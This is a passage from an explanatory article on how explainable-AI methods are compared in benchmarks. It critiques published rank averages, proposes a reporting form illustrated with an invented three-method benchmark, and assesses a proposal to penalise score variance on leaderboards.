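| Kernel SHAP, zero reference | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| LIME, sparsity 1.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |

The order of these four versions reverses completely. VARSHAP is second or third in both columns, which helps its overall average. But a reader who cares about faithfulness must first decide which replacement suits their data.

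Some settings also seem to be missing from the published averages. An average of nine whole-number ranks must be a multiple of one ninth, as the complexity averages are. But the faithfulness averages are all multiples of one eighth, and the robustness averages are all multiples of one seventh, so the faithfulness metrics seem to cover only eight settings and the robustness metrics only seven. The tables don't show which ones are missing. The overall average for Kernel SHAP with background data is also hard to reproduce. The paper gives 3.74, but the method's ranks on the 12 metrics average 4.12.

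Ma and colleagues report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks within four families of metrics. The fourth family, plausibility, measures how well an explanation matches the tumour that doctors outlined. These are the results for three of the 13 methods:

| Method | Faithfulness: mean, median, SD | Robustness: mean | Plausibility: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 4.5, 3.0, 3.8 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
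| Integrated Gradients | 4.7, 3.5, 4.1 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7, 4.0, 3.5 | 9.4 | 4.0 |

Reporting each family of metrics separately shows that Integrated Gradients has the worst robustness of all 13 methods, though it is among the best for faithfulness and plausibility. The standard deviations show that each method's rank varies widely across the faithfulness metrics, but not how the ranks would change with another training run, because the study used one network and one random split of 651 patients. Score-CAM's lead of 0.2 over Integrated Gradients in average rank is equivalent to two places on one of the ten metrics.

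Unlike *VARSHAP*, the study reports how well its network predicts. The C-index is 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the network ranks every comparable pair of patients correctly by risk. A doctor can therefore see that these explanations describe a fairly weak predictor.

The average ranks of 13 methods should average 7, and they do for robustness, complexity and plausibility. For faithfulness, they average only 5.9, probably because many methods got the same score on some metrics and each was given the best of the tied ranks. If so, part of the faithfulness ranking comes from metrics that barely separated the methods, and scores for each metric would show which ones. Two of the standard deviations for plausibility are printed as 8.0, but the largest possible value for six ranks between 1 and 13 is 6.6. They are probably misprints for 0.8.

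### A form for reporting results

A short form can record what readers need to interpret a comparison. This one describes an invented benchmark of three methods, A, B and C:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Loans and Sensors, both fixed before any scoring; none dropped |
| Classifiers | Boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset |
| Accuracy from always guessing the commoner class | 0.70 on Loans, 0.50 on Sensors |
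| Inputs explained | 200 random test rows per run, including wrong predictions |
| Explainer budget | 500 predictions per explanation for every method |
| Metric | Faithfulness correlation; higher is better |
| Replacement for removed features | Values from random training rows |
| Seeds | Five, each with a new split, training run, explanations and metric samples |

The form should include the budget because default settings can give methods very different budgets. Guo and colleagues list their settings, so readers can work out that occlusion made about 64 predictions for each image, while LIME and Kernel SHAP made ten. The form should also name the accuracy measure. Gevaert and colleagues report ordinary accuracy for most of their smaller images but top-five accuracy for large photographs, which counts a prediction as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. A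 top-five accuracy of 84% isn't comparable with an ordinary accuracy of 90%.

The scores come next, with the mean and standard deviation over the five seeds:

| Setting | Accuracy | A | B | C | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
| Loans, neural network | 0.78 | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
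| Sensors, boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Sensors, neural network | 0.93 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | −0.01 ± 0.02 |

The random attributions are there for reference and don't take a place in the ranking. All three methods clearly beat them in every setting.

Pairwise wins follow, counted by setting, and the average rank comes last:

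| Comparison | Wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 2–2 |
| A against C | 3–1 |
| B against C | 4–0 |

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| B | 1.50 |
| A | 1.75 |
| C | 2.75 |

A reader who saw only the last table would choose B, even though A and B won two settings each and would tie at 1.50 without C. The scores show that A is better with boosted trees on both datasets and B is better with neural networks, which neither summary reveals. A bank that uses boosted trees should start with A.

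The bank should still test A on its own data, because the benchmark has only two datasets.

### Should leaderboards reward consistency?

Elangovan and Ting propose another addition, in a position paper published in July 2026. They want leaderboards to report how much a classifier's score depends on the explanation method, and to penalise classifiers that do well under one method and badly under another. For classifier M, they would calculate the variance of its stability scores over a set of explanation methods:

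σ²(M) = the average of (score under each method − M's mean score)²

They point out that the calculation needs only small changes to existing benchmarks. The calculation would also make it harder to publish a favourable score from one explanation method and leave out the rest.

Applied to their own chest X-ray results, the formula gives:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Variance | Lower score |
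|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.00002 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.0045 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.0046 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 would get almost the same penalty, although InceptionV3's explanations are much more stable under both methods. A classifier that scored 0.10 under both would get no penalty. The variance also depends on which explanation methods are included, and adding methods very similar to one already included could lower it without making the classifier's explanations more reliable.

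Elangovan and Ting compare their proposal to benchmarks that penalise image classifiers for failing on slightly altered pictures. Those benchmarks can count failures because each picture has a correct label, whereas two explanation methods can give different stability scores without either score being wrong.

The lower of the two scores would be a better summary than the variance. It penalises InceptionV3 for its result under Grad-CAM++ but still ranks that model well above ResNet50V2. The lower score also depends on which methods the benchmark includes, so readers would need the separate scores as well. Elangovan and Ting agree that leaderboards should publish the separate scores.

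The proposal scores classifiers, but a benchmark could apply the same formula to explanation methods by calculating the variance of each method's scores across settings. In the invented benchmark, the variance would be 0.021 for A and 0.0005 for B, correctly showing that A's performance depends more on the setting. But random attributions would have the lowest variance, because they score about 0 in every setting. Variance can be a useful extra column in a table of scores, but the table shouldn't rank methods by it.
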